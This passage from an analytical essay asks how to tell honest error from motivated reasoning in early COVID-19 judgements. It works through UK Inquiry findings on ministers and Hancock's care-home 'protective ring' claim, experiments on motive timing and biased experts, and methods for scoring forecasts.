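| January | Three scientists expect mild cases to spread the virus, with significant mortality in vulnerable groups and little hope of a widely available vaccine within a year. | The scientists, two of whom were in touch with the chief medical officer for England and the government's chief scientific adviser |
| 22 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) reports some evidence of spread between people. | Everyone |
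| 30–31 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, and England confirms the first two UK cases. | Everyone |
| 10 February | Imperial College London estimates an infection fatality rate of about 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 4%. | Everyone |
| 18 February | Government advisers record that Public Health England can cope with five new cases a week, and perhaps 50 if it expands. | Officials and advisers |
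| 24 February | A study in the *Lancet* describes people who are infectious before they have symptoms. | Everyone |
| 5 March | The chief medical officer for England tells MPs of a "large iceberg" of people who have asymptomatic transmission. | Everyone |
| 13 March | It is clear that true case numbers are several times higher than earlier estimates. | Officials and advisers |

The entry for 18 February comes from the minutes of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, or SAGE, which gathers experts to advise the government in a crisis. The public could not read those minutes until late May. Ministers did not attend SAGE, but they could still learn its views. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of the full report, explains that SAGE first met on 22 January and that departments sent observers, whose job included taking the advice back to their organisations.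 SAGE gave an agreed view, which is convenient for a minister but hides how far individual scientists disagreed. An assessor estimating the range of reasonable opinion therefore also needs to find out what individual scientists thought.

By mid-February, a disinterested reader of the evidence could have expected anything from very few British deaths to hundreds of thousands. According to Hallett, the governments knew that up to 80% of the population might catch the virus in the worst case. In a country of 67 million, that is about 54 million infections, or about 540,000 deaths at a fatality rate of 1%. But governments plan for a worst case without necessarily expecting it. A reader who assumed a tenth as many infections and the lowest fatality rate in Imperial's range would have estimated about 27,000 deaths. It was also still possible to hope that other countries would contain the virus,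 as they had contained SARS in 2003. A minister who privately thought a large British epidemic less likely than not could therefore have held that view honestly.

The claim that Britain was ready for such an epidemic held up much less well. If Public Health England could handle five new cases a week, a tenfold expansion would have kept pace with only 3.3 doublings. At the doubling times of five to seven days that researchers had published by then, cases would have outgrown the larger system in 17 to 23 days. This calculation uses only information available at the time, and the faster European doubling time of about three days would shorten the period to ten days. Matt Hancock, health secretary at the time, agreed in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that neither testing nor contact tracing had any "capacity for expansion to industrial scale". He blamed a doctrine that he said most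 of the western world had shared before the pandemic.

The list should also include reassuring evidence. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second out of 195 countries for epidemic readiness. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* describes a "widely held view" that the country was well prepared. People with no political stake also held this view, which counts against wishful thinking as the main explanation. The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, had already blamed "groupthink" for weakening the advice ministers received about preparedness. Groupthink can lead a group to share an error even if nobody in it wants the conclusion to be true.

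In the full report, under the heading "Lost time", Hallett distinguishes between two periods in much the same way. She accepts that it was reasonable to watch and wait at first, but she does not accept uncertainty as an excuse for inaction from mid-February. The evidence on capacity supports her. There were so few tests and contact tracers that by the time a large epidemic was certain, it would be too late to use them, so uncertainty about whether one would come was a reason to prepare.

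### Did ministers avoid the evidence?

Several facts about February could suggest that they did. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that the Cabinet did not meet during the half-term break and mentions palpable "scepticism" in government. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the government's crisis committee, COBRA, did not meet in mid-February although British cases were being reported. The BMA, the doctors' union, points out that Prime Minister Boris Johnson did not chair the committee until 2 March. By then the virus had spread to Italy, and the Inquiry counts that spread among the "clear warning signs".

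Skipping a meeting is avoidance only if the person expected to hear something unwelcome there. When newspapers first criticised Johnson's absence, in April 2020, the government replied that the secretary of state responsible for a subject normally chairs the committee. That reason is plausible, and it would have applied whether the news was good or bad. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Hallett faulted Johnson for being too "optimistic" in early 2020, which describes the direction of his error but not its cause. Showing motivated reasoning would require evidence that he took in reassuring advice and neglected the rest.

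Decision-makers also received "misleading assurances" from the Department of Health and Social Care, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found made it harder for them to see the danger. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* quotes the finding that Hancock gave Downing Street unjustified assurances that his department was managing the crisis effectively. Garden Court North's barristers represented bereaved families at the Inquiry, so they had an interest in stressing this, but the finding is Hallett's. It makes honest error more likely in Johnson's case, because a prime minister who believed that testing was in hand because the responsible department said so was relying on the usual source. The same belief would be harder to excuse in someone inside the department.

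The most consequential gap in the evidence was the number of people infected. On 11 March the health service in England said that laboratories were processing about 1,500 tests a day. The next day the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms at home and kept the tests for hospital patients. Scarcity explains this decision better than a wish for low numbers, even though it looks like a choice not to know how far the virus had spread. The shortage was real, sick patients had a strong claim on the tests, and the government was becoming more alarmed at the time. It is fairer to criticise the earlier failure to build more capacity, though carelessness or misplaced confidence could explain that failure.

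### Does the Inquiry itself judge with hindsight?

Hallett took evidence for years after everyone knew how the first wave had ended, so Fischhoff's results apply to her and her witnesses as much as to anyone else. She was aware of the problem, and Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reports that she accepted that ministers lacked data at first and should be judged on whether they acted reasonably in the circumstances of the time. Her criticism of February also rests largely on what governments already knew that month, as a dated list requires.

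Her best-known number is more open to the objection. The report's summary stated that modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or just after 16 March 2020, a week before the actual one, would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation objected, in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, that "established" overstated the certainty of a model that depends on assumptions. It had also checked the model's assumptions with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial College epidemiologist who gave the evidence. The model placed both the lockdown of 23 March and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. The regulator did not question the Inquiry's conclusions.

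In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's secretary replied that "established" had been too definitive, and that the main text says a lockdown a week earlier "could have" had this effect. He added that the published paper had not made the point about voluntary measures clear. He also said that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence, including a consensus among witnesses that lockdown should have come a week sooner.

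The correction matters for anyone using the figure to judge what ministers believed. Moving the voluntary measures forward by a week puts them on 9 March. By the Inquiry's own account, it was clear on 13 March that cases were several times more numerous than earlier estimates. So part of the 23,000 depends on action four days before that evidence was clear, while a lockdown on 16 March would have come three days after it. A critic of the delay from 13 March can rely on that evidence alone, but a critic of the failure to act on 9 March has to rely on earlier, weaker signs.

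The death toll shows how much harm the delay may have done, but not whether wishful thinking, bad advice or slow government procedures caused the delay. The ministers' reasoning would have been just as good or bad if the models had instead estimated that acting sooner would have saved 2,000 lives.

Phillips, a scientist who worked in Downing Street during the pandemic, makes a different complaint. He writes in *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1* that the Inquiry's account "bears little resemblance" to what he saw. But he joined in April 2020, so his testimony is first-hand for later decisions and not for the weeks before the first lockdown.

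### The "protective ring" round care homes

Claims about what one's own government has already done leave much less room for honest error than forecasts do. Hancock told the press in Downing Street on 15 May 2020 that ministers had been trying "right from the start" to put a "protective ring" round care homes. On 18 May he told the House of Commons that they had absolutely done it. *No Protective Ring Around the Care Homes* (The System on Trial, 2026), from a blog critical of the government, gives both statements and their dates.

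Hancock's wording changed from a claim that the government had tried to put a protective ring around care homes, which a few early measures might support, to a claim that it had succeeded. In the Commons he cited £3.2 billion of funding as part of the ring. The funding gives the claim some support if "protective ring" meant money, but most listeners would have taken it to mean that the government had kept the virus away from residents.

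The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2026) published its report on the care sector on 20 October. Hallett found Matt Hancock's claim of a protective ring around care homes unfounded and said that "quite the opposite was true", as Fox and Pickover (2026) reported for the Press Association in *Matt Hancock’s care home protective ring claim ‘unfounded’, Covid report finds*. Some coverage put the finding next to the number of deaths. *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* (Marsden, 2026) gives more than 43,000 deaths with Covid among people in care homes between March 2020 and July 2022. Most of that period came after Hancock made the claim, so the total does not belong on a list of what could be known in May 2020.

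Until mid-April 2020, as The System on Trial notes, no policy required hospitals to test or isolate patients before discharging them to care homes. The *Lancet* study and the chief medical officer's remark about an "iceberg" of silent transmission both date from before mid-March, when the government told hospitals to free up beds by discharging patients. The Herald also cites health service guidance of 3 March that people without symptoms should stay indoors and avoid others if they had travelled to affected areas or been near a confirmed case. The newspaper concludes that the discharge policy was "expedient" because hospitals feared running out of room and the priority was to make space. If so, the policy was a judgement about which harm to risk, and ministers could have defended it as one. The claim made in May that there had been a protective ring around care homes from the start is a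 separate matter, and the dates of the government's own rules contradict it.

### When the evidence is in the speaker's own department

A company head who misjudges the virus can say that he hadn't seen the evidence because the data were in somebody else's laboratory. That excuse is weaker for a minister speaking about his own department's record, because his staff can easily check a statement before he makes it. If nobody checked, an assessor has more reason to ask why.

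A department can know things that its minister does not. In April 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's March and early April 2020 guidance on discharging hospital patients to care homes was unlawful, because the people who drafted it had failed to consider the danger to residents from patients without symptoms. A spokesman for Matt Hancock, who was health secretary when the guidance was issued, responded that the court had cleared ministers of wrongdoing and that Public Health England, an agency of Hancock's department, had not told them what it knew about transmission by people without symptoms. If that account is right, the evidence existed but did not reach Hancock, which would be a serious organisational failure and an honest error on his part.

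That reply explains the decisions made in March better than it explains what the health secretary said in May. By 15 May the government's testing rule for discharged patients was a month old, and he hardly needed a scientific briefing to know that it had not been there "right from the start". But he may not have understood how exposed the homes had been before the rule was introduced. Joanna Killian, giving evidence for the Local Government Association, which represents councils, said that too few very senior people in the department understood adult social care. The National Care Forum (2025), an association of care providers, quoted her in its closing submission. If she is right, a minister could have listed some funding and guidance, heard no objection from his officials, and believed that this amounted to protection.

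In a statement discussed at a hearing of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), Killian also wrote that the notion of a protective ring "was known to be untrue". The phrase does not identify who knew. Care managers who had received untested patients had reason to know, but their knowledge counts against Hancock only if it reached him or he took steps to avoid it. Hallett's word "unfounded" has the same limit, since it describes the grounds for the claim rather than Hancock's state of mind.

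Another weakness of advice from inside a department is that the department has an interest in its own reputation. Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's chief medical officer, was also part of the senior management of its health department, and told the Inquiry that he was conscious of seeming to "wear two hats". He maintained that his professional advice was independent, but Hallett found it hard to see how the department's position and interests could not have informed it, and recommended making the post independent. An evidence list should therefore record who supplied each item as well as when, because ten reassuring briefings from the office whose performance is in question may amount to only one piece of evidence.

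The most useful documents for judging Hancock's "protective ring" claim would be the drafts and briefing notes for the 15 May press conference. If officials warned him that the claim was wrong, he either saw the evidence and discounted it or did not believe what he said. If they supplied the phrase, with a list of measures to support it, honest error becomes more plausible. If he asked them not to check the claim, he was avoiding the evidence.

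## Finding the motive and whether it came before the belief

A list of evidence can show that a belief was hard to justify, but not that the person wanted to hold it. Accusers usually try to show motive by pointing to an interest, such as the hotels of Ischgl or a minister's career. A remark like "he had a business to protect" is too vague to test, because it is as true of a hotelier who closed early as of one who stayed open.

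### Describing the motive

An assessor needs to record what the person stood to gain or lose, which conclusion that interest favoured, when the person learned of it, and whether another interest favoured the opposite conclusion.

What the gain depended on also matters. A hotelier with full bookings gains if guests believe that the village is safe, and so has a reason to call it safe whether or not it is. That motive suggests an insincere statement at least as much as motivated reasoning. An investor with airline shares gains if the epidemic really is mild, but loses money by selling too late if it isn't. The investor therefore has reason both to hope for a mild epidemic and to forecast accurately. The American employees whom Orhun and colleagues surveyed had nobody to persuade, but optimism could still spare them worry. Wishful thinking had little downside for them, because they had to return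 to the workplace whatever they believed, though it may have made them careless afterwards.

| Motive | When it favours a mild forecast | When it favours a grim forecast | What to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Closures would cut the person's income. | The income comes from tests, vaccines or research on epidemics. | Contracts, bookings, share purchases |
| Reputation | The person made a name by criticising false alarms. | The person made a name by warning of pandemics. | Earlier books, talks and interviews |
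| A public position already taken | The person has told people not to worry. | The person has called for strict measures. | The first public statement |
| Political loyalty | The person's party opposes restrictions, or would take the blame for an epidemic. | The person's party favours restrictions, or would gain from the government's failure. | Party ties, date of taking office |
| Fear | The person has to face the danger anyway. | The person can avoid the danger and wants to feel right to do so. | The day exposure became unavoidable |
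| Cost to the institution of a mistake | It suffered for an earlier false alarm. | It suffered for an earlier missed outbreak. | The earlier episode |

The last row is easy to confuse with a value judgement. An agency that hesitates because it remembers being ridiculed after its last false alarm may only be weighing how bad each mistake would be, as the ski-resort official did. It is engaging in motivated reasoning only if the fear of ridicule also lowers its estimate of the risk.

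Most people with a stake in a judgement have more than one. In 2020, a manufacturer such as Tesla could lose money from closing its car factories and also from an outbreak among its workers. In the first week of March 2020, officials in Tyrol had a reason to hope that the infections had happened elsewhere, because they had a local economy to protect. But a resort that makes its guests ill may lose more than the last weeks of one season, so the officials also had a reason to find out the truth quickly. An assessor who counts only the season's income will overestimate how much bias their interests would produce.

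### A motive for anyone

A hostile assessor could use this table to find a motive for anybody. They could accuse an epidemiologist who warns of disaster of wanting grants and media attention, or accuse one who urges calm of wanting to please the government.

A motive that nearly everyone has does little to separate biased people from unbiased ones. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% suspicion that a forecaster is biased, and that all biased forecasters and 80% of unbiased ones have some stake in their conclusions. Learning that this forecaster has a stake multiplies the odds of bias by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raises the suspicion to only 24%. A large, specific stake that favours the forecaster's conclusion is less common. If 60% of biased forecasters and only 20% of unbiased ones have such a stake, finding one triples the odds and raises the suspicion from 20% to 43%. That would justify a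 closer look at the forecaster's reasoning, but the forecaster is still more likely to be unbiased than biased, so the assessor needs other evidence to confirm the accusation.

An assessor can guard against inventing a motive to fit the error by asking what motive they would have named if the person had erred in the other direction. If British ministers had closed the schools in February 2020 for an epidemic that never came, critics could have said that they wanted to look decisive. If the assessor can think of a motive just as easily for either error, neither motive explains much. The assessor can also describe the person's motive before looking at the forecast.

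### The timing test

A date can rule out a motive, as an old forecast could for adviser A. When Matt Hancock told the House of Commons about the protective ring on 18 May 2020, he already had his own weaker statement of 15 May to defend. That motive might help explain why the claim grew stronger, though loose speech would explain it too. The same motive cannot explain the claim of 15 May, for which an assessor would need an older one, such as concern for his department's record.

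The timing test is to check whether people already knew which conclusion would suit them when they first read the evidence. Those who knew can pass over the inconvenient parts as they read, while those who learn it only afterwards have already taken those parts in and have less room to distort them.

The order in which an unbiased person receives evidence does not affect their final belief. In the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence adds a number to a running total, and the total is the same in any order. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that this holds even when one piece of information changes the meaning of another, provided the person ends up with both. Someone who learns late that a report came from an unreliable source can reinterpret it and reach the same belief as someone who knew from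 the start.

Little and Nunnari then add to Bayes' rule a chance that the person takes in and remembers each piece of evidence. If knowing the motive raises that chance for welcome evidence and lowers it for unwelcome evidence, it matters whether the person learns of the motive before or after seeing the evidence. Suppose an adviser thinks a mild and a severe epidemic equally likely, and reads two reports. One is four times as likely if a severe epidemic is coming, and the other is four times as likely if a mild one is. The reports cancel out, so an adviser who takes in both still puts the chance of a severe epidemic at 50%. Now suppose advisers hear beforehand of a bonus that depends on the epidemic being mild, and half of them overlook the alarming report as a result. That half end at 20%, which brings the group's average down to 35%. Advisers who hear of the bonus only after reading both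 reports stay at 50%.

This assumes that people do not go back over everything they have read once the motive appears. Little and Nunnari consider the assumption reasonable, because re-evaluating old information takes effort and people cannot recall what they never memorised. But their experiments lasted minutes. An official with weeks to think about an unwelcome report might still dismiss it, so a motive that appears late can still bias a judgement, though less than one that was there from the start.

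The order can also matter for reasons unrelated to motive. People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, and they remember a vague text better if they know its subject before reading it. And the test can't detect a wish that affected only the prior belief.

In an epidemic the evidence arrives over months, so an assessor has to check whether the motive came first for each item on the list. A company head who bought shares on 1 March could have read the February studies before having that financial motive, but not the studies that came out in April.

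### Paid advisers and assigned arguments

The economist Uri Gneezy and colleagues used the timing test on paid advisers in their 2020 paper *Bribing the Self*. The advisers earned money for recommending a particular option, and some learned of this before they examined the options and others afterwards. Little and Nunnari count the paper among several studies in which knowing the incentive first made its effect larger. This helps to separate motivated reasoning from insincerity, because an adviser who simply wanted the money could recommend the paid option whenever they learned of the payment. If the advice is more slanted when advisers know of the payment from the start, part of the slant probably comes from how they read the evidence. The pattern is common, but a 2025 study of consumers deciding whether to avoid carbon emissions did not find it.

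Little and Nunnari looked for the same pattern in politics. They recruited about 1,500 Americans who identified as Democrats or Republicans and asked each about three proposals that US states had recently voted on. All three had supporters and opponents in both parties. Participants said how likely they would be to vote for a proposal, then read four short pieces of information about it. They also had to write an argument for or against it, and earned a bonus if the researchers judged the argument more persuasive than another participant's. The researchers chose each participant's side at random, and also chose at random whether to reveal it before the participant read the information.

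At the end, participants again said how likely they would be to vote for the proposal. Among those who had learned their side after reading, people assigned to argue in favour were 7.1 percentage points more likely to support the proposal than people assigned to argue against it. The gap was nearly 12 points among those who had learned their side before reading. The 4.7-point difference between these gaps had a standard error of 1.3, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

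It is less certain how much of the extra gap came from distorted reading. Participants answered again after each piece of information. Between the first and fourth pieces, those who knew they would argue for the proposal moved about 2 points towards it, relative to those who knew they would argue against it. That is about half of the order effect, but Little and Nunnari had not planned this analysis in advance. Some of the rest may have arisen because people who learned their side early shifted twice, once when they learned it and once when they wrote the argument. In memory tests, participants remembered convenient information slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

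A companion experiment, also with about 1,500 people, used party loyalty instead of an assigned side. Participants read about six proposals, such as a 2024 Colorado proposal to introduce ranked-choice voting. For each, they saw one reason for or against it and the names of real politicians who had supported and opposed it. Because politicians in both parties had taken each side, the researchers could make a proposal look either Democratic or Republican by choosing which names to show.

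Support was about 12 points higher when participants' own party appeared to endorse a proposal than when the other party did, while a positive rather than a negative reason raised it by only about 4 or 5. People also rated reasons that fitted their existing view about 10 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale. Seeing the endorsement first did not increase its effect. The estimate was slightly negative, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 1 point. People who sincerely trust their own party's judgement would behave in this way, though many observers would call the endorsement effect and the higher ratings motivated reasoning.

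So an expert's party membership is a weaker ground for suspicion than a duty to argue for a conclusion. The experiments are a limited guide to the pandemic, because the participants came from an online panel and the proposals were not ones that people already associated with a party. Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians, their staff and journalists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters because they spend so much time arguing, but they tested no professionals. If they are right, the relevant date is when a person took on the job of defending a policy, since a minister who gives weekly press conferences, for example, knows which side they will argue before the next report arrives.

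### The café and the office

The arguments in that experiment had no consequences outside it, but in *Motivated Risk Assessments* (2021) the economist Marco Islam describes a field experiment on a decision that could spread the virus. In March and April 2021, when Swedish cafés were open and students were not yet vaccinated, 434 students at Lund University rated how dangerous it was to visit a café. They then learned that they would receive a voucher for one in the city centre. Islam randomly gave some students a voucher worth about €10 and others one worth about €1.50. To use it, students had to activate it on their phones just before the visit, when they unexpectedly had to rate the danger again. Everyone gave a final rating after 15 days.

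Nearly half of the students with the larger voucher used it (107 of 218), compared with 19 of the 216 with the smaller one. Over the two weeks, as the local infection rate rose by about 40%, students with the smaller voucher came to see cafés as more dangerous, while those with the larger voucher came to see them as less dangerous. The two changes differed by 0.24 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to where 59% of the others see more danger. The pattern was similar when students were offered a cash prize for accurately estimating what share of new infections came from cafés and restaurants. The estimate fell by 3.3 percentage points more among those with the larger voucher.

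Among the 126 students who used a voucher, perceived danger had already fallen by about a third of a standard deviation when they activated it. They had not yet entered the café, so they could not have learned from experience that it was safe. Perceived danger did not fall further after the visit, and the fall was as large among students who found the café busy as among those who found it quiet. Islam also found no sign that students with the larger voucher had looked for more information about the virus.

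This before-and-after comparison has a weakness: students chose whether to use their voucher, and one who had honestly become less worried for some other reason would also have been more likely to go. Comparing all the students with each voucher avoids that problem, because students received their vouchers at random, but everyone gave the final rating after any visit. The case for motivated reasoning rests on the two comparisons together.

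The change was mainly in students' worry about infecting others, which fell by 0.28 standard deviations relative to the group with the smaller voucher. Their worry about their own health changed by about 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Islam's explanation is that risk to others is more abstract, so beliefs about it are easier to adjust. People may also be less careful with a belief when a mistake would harm others rather than themselves. Either explanation would apply to an official or company head whose decisions mostly put other people at risk.

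Such a person's own account of what they used to think is a poor substitute for a dated record. Islam offered students a prize for recalling their first ratings correctly. Compared with the other students, those with the larger voucher tended to remember their ratings as lower than they had been. Islam had also given half the students information about the long-term effects of the disease and the danger to older people. This made cafés seem more dangerous, but Islam found no sign that it weakened the effect of the voucher.

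In the survey by Orhun and colleagues, the motive was fear. Employers had set the return dates, so the researchers could compare people who would face the same kind of risk at different times. People close to their return were also optimistic about how ill they would become if they caught the virus. The survey covered more than 3,800 people, and the University of Michigan School of Information reports that the pattern did not differ by education, income or political beliefs. The shift was larger among older and sicker employees, which Orhun explained as an attempt to deaden their worries.

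Employers did not set the dates at random, however, and those with safer buildings may have called people back sooner. The researchers checked for this, and safer offices would not explain why people close to their return also thought their homes less safe than others did. The result is a reason not to assume that frightened people exaggerate. A hospital manager or minister who dreads an epidemic and cannot escape it has a motive to believe that it will be mild.

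### Experts hired by one side

Experts trained to judge risk might resist a bias that sways students and office workers. The best evidence on this comes from forensic experts. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files. They misled some into thinking that they were working for the prosecution and others that they were working for the defence. The experts scored each offender on two standard risk-assessment instruments. Those who believed that the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher scores, with differences between the groups of up to 0.85 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

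The deception was necessary because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains. In real trials, a gap between the two sides' experts might result only from how the lawyers chose them. Murrie and colleagues assigned the sides themselves, so the gap must have come from the experts' beliefs about who had hired them.

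The largest figure applies to only some of the experts' judgements. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, note that the effect was stronger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to the assessor's judgement, than on a more standardised tool for predicting reoffending. Early estimates of the danger of COVID-19 were more like the checklist ratings, since experts had to choose which cases to count and how to allow for undetected infections.

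Other experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert review one set in which letters from the two sides shifted participants' judgements and another in which similar letters did not. In their own experiment, they gave a summary of a child sexual abuse case to 159 psychologists and psychology students with some knowledge of the field. They told some participants that they were working for the defence, others that they were working for the alleged victim's lawyers, and the rest that they were working for the court. The three groups did not differ significantly in how credible they found the allegation, but participants working for the defence stressed evidence against it more than those working for the alleged victim did. An assessor should therefore look at which evidence an expert chose to emphasise, even when the conclusion is unremarkable.

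Half of the participants had to use a method from intelligence analysis, listing the rival explanations in a table and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. This did not significantly reduce the slant. An assessor of a pandemic forecaster has to do something similar, so one who works for a party to the dispute should not expect the method to make them impartial.

None of this tested timing, because the experts knew their side before they read the files. The results show that a motive can change what professionals report, but they do not show whether the professionals believed what they reported. Otzipka and Volbert mention team spirit, selective attention and financial dependence as possible causes. An expert who skews a score to keep a client may do so knowingly. Randy Otto, a forensic psychologist, told Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* that colleagues sincerely think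 their opinions are unaffected by who hires them. If he is right, an expert's assurance of impartiality is weak evidence, because biased experts would give it as readily as unbiased ones.

### Comparing people who lack the stake

An assessor cannot change a person's motive outside an experiment, but can look for people who had the same information and no stake in the conclusion. If they made the same mistake, a motive is not needed to explain it. This comparison mattered in the British case because people outside politics also thought the country was well prepared.

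A conclusion is also weaker evidence of bias when more disinterested experts reached it. Suppose that 40% of them expected a mild epidemic. Even if every biased forecaster expected one, a biased forecaster would be at most 2.5 times (1/0.4) as likely to do so as an unbiased one. The forecast could then raise a 20% suspicion of bias to no more than 38%. If only 5% of disinterested experts expected a mild epidemic, the limit would be 20 times, and the suspicion could reach 83%.

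Good comparisons are hard to find. Iceland's chief epidemiologist, who suspected Ischgl when Tyrol's chief medical officer did not, had no ski season to protect. But that also meant a false warning about Ischgl would have done his country little harm. He also had information from the travellers' cases in Iceland, and an assessor would have to check how much of it had reached Tyrol and when. A person without a financial stake may have a different one. Physicians, for example, have political loyalties like anyone else.

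Comparing people who have a stake with well-informed, disinterested people can mislead the assessor if the first group chose their stake because of what they already believed. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in American jurisdictions with the death penalty. They filled in a questionnaire with a maximum score of 9, where higher scores meant more support for the penalty, and said whose requests they would accept in a capital case. The 140 who would work for the defence, the prosecution or the court scored 3.3 on average. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.0, and the 42 who would take no capital cases averaged 2.7.

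A comparison of the experts who appear for each side could therefore find a difference in outlook even if being hired had changed nobody's mind. Neal's evidence for this is one-sided, since no psychologist was willing to work for the prosecution but not the defence, and it relies on what people said they would do. Neal treats self-selection as adding to the effect that Murrie and colleagues found, and both may operate in the same courtroom. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts and found that they reported risk scores differently depending on the side they usually worked for. Because the experts were not randomly assigned to sides, either self-selection or the effect of being hired could explain the difference.

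The same thing can happen with jobs and causes in an epidemic. People who think society worries too much about infection may be more willing to run a tourist board or join a campaign against closures, and people who worry a great deal about it may train as epidemiologists. If the tourist board's forecasts then turn out milder than the epidemiologists', the difference in views may have existed before anyone had a stake. Employers also select people for views they already hold. A minister who wants reassurance can appoint an adviser who has always been optimistic. The adviser may then give honest advice that serves the minister's wish, and any motivated reasoning lies in the minister's choice of adviser.

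Comparisons are more informative when people did not choose their stake, as with the employees whose firms set the return date. When people did choose it, an assessor can look at what they believed beforehand. If an official took outbreaks seriously until being appointed to a tourism job, then began to doubt that they were serious without any new evidence that would have persuaded an outsider, the job is a more likely cause of the doubt than the official's earlier outlook.

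## Scoring the track record

If someone's wishes consistently bias their judgement, their forecasts should err more often in the direction that suits them. One forecast can't reveal this bias, but a long record might. Many statements that people remember as failed forecasts weren't forecasts, so an assessor has to identify the forecasts in the record before scoring it.

### Forecasts and scenarios

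A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually by some date, while a conditional scenario is a claim about what would happen if some condition held, for example if nobody changed their behaviour. If the condition does not hold, the outcome cannot show whether the scenario was right.

Imperial College London produced a well-known pair of estimates for COVID-19 deaths in Britain. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) gives the figures as 510,000 without restrictions and 20,000 with them. Nobody can score the 510,000 figure, because Britain did impose restrictions. The 20,000 figure is closer to a forecast, and it looks too low, since the official count had reached 75,346 by the end of 2020. This comparison is rough because the restrictions in the model may differ from the ones Britain adopted.

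*Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* defends such grim numbers as explicit worst cases, and adds that a dire prediction can change people's behaviour and so reduce infections. That is true, but a forecaster could use it to excuse any overestimate. An assessor can guard against this by accepting only conditions that the forecaster stated at the time, and by scoring whichever scenario came closest to events.

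When a forecast depends on a condition, it can be hard to say whether the condition was met. In late April 2020, McAndrew and Reich asked American disease modellers how many cases a day Georgia would report in mid-May (*An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, 2022). The modellers' combined answer was 1,044 if the state loosened its restrictions and 487 if it did not. The actual number was a little under 600. McAndrew and Reich compared this with the lower forecast, which was 18% too low, because on 30 April the state extended its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk. But Ioannidis and colleagues treat Georgia as having reopened that spring. If they are right, the forecast to score is 1,044, which was 75% too high. An assessor should decide what would count as meeting the condition before looking at the result.

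Some published numbers are closer to advice about how much to prepare for than to predictions. In March 2020, Petropoulos and Makridakis wrote in *Forecasting the novel coronavirus COVID-19* that the risks were "far from symmetric" because underestimating the spread was more dangerous than overestimating it. A forecaster who agrees may publish a high figure on purpose, for the same reason that an official may close a ski resort at a 30% risk of an outbreak. The assessor needs to know whether the number was a best guess or a planning figure.

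### Ranges and signs

A range with a stated probability is more useful than a single number because it shows how sure the forecaster was. It also lets evaluators check calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If forecasters give ranges that they think have a 75% chance of containing the answer, about three in four of those ranges should contain it. If far fewer do, the forecasters were overconfident.

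Anyone could achieve a high hit rate by giving absurdly wide ranges, so a good score also penalises width. For each range, the score that Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, use is

score = width of the range + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome missed it,

where α is the probability that the forecaster left for outcomes outside the range. Lower scores are better. For a 75% range, α is 0.25, so every unit of distance costs eight points. Suppose that in April 2020 a confident expert expected 20,000 to 50,000 British deaths by the end of the year, while a cautious one expected 20,000 to 100,000. With 75,346 deaths, the confident expert scores 30,000 + 8 × 25,346 = 232,768, and the cautious one scores 80,000. Bosse and colleagues combine several such ranges and keep the penalties for overprediction and underprediction apart, which preserves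 the direction of the error.

The simplest signed error is the forecast minus the outcome. Epidemics grow by multiplication, though, so it often makes more sense to use

signed log error = ln(forecast / outcome),

which is −0.69 for a forecast of half the true number and +0.69 for one of double. The choice can change the verdict. When Bosse and colleagues scored forecasts of British cases in raw numbers, the overestimates made near the peak dominated, and a crowd of human forecasters did slightly worse than the official combination of models. On the log scale, the earlier underestimates counted for more and the crowd did better.

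The assessor also has to work out whether a high or a low estimate would suit the forecaster. Someone who wants restrictions to end will welcome a low infection fatality rate. For a given number of deaths, more infections mean a lower rate, so a high estimate of infections suits this person, even though it may sound alarming.

### How far disinterested experts missed

To judge whether an error is suspicious, one needs to know how often people without a stake made the same one. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Participants gave a best guess and a 75% range for four quantities at the end of the year.

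| Quantity | Outcome | Experts' median guess | Public's median guess | Experts whose 75% range contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% |

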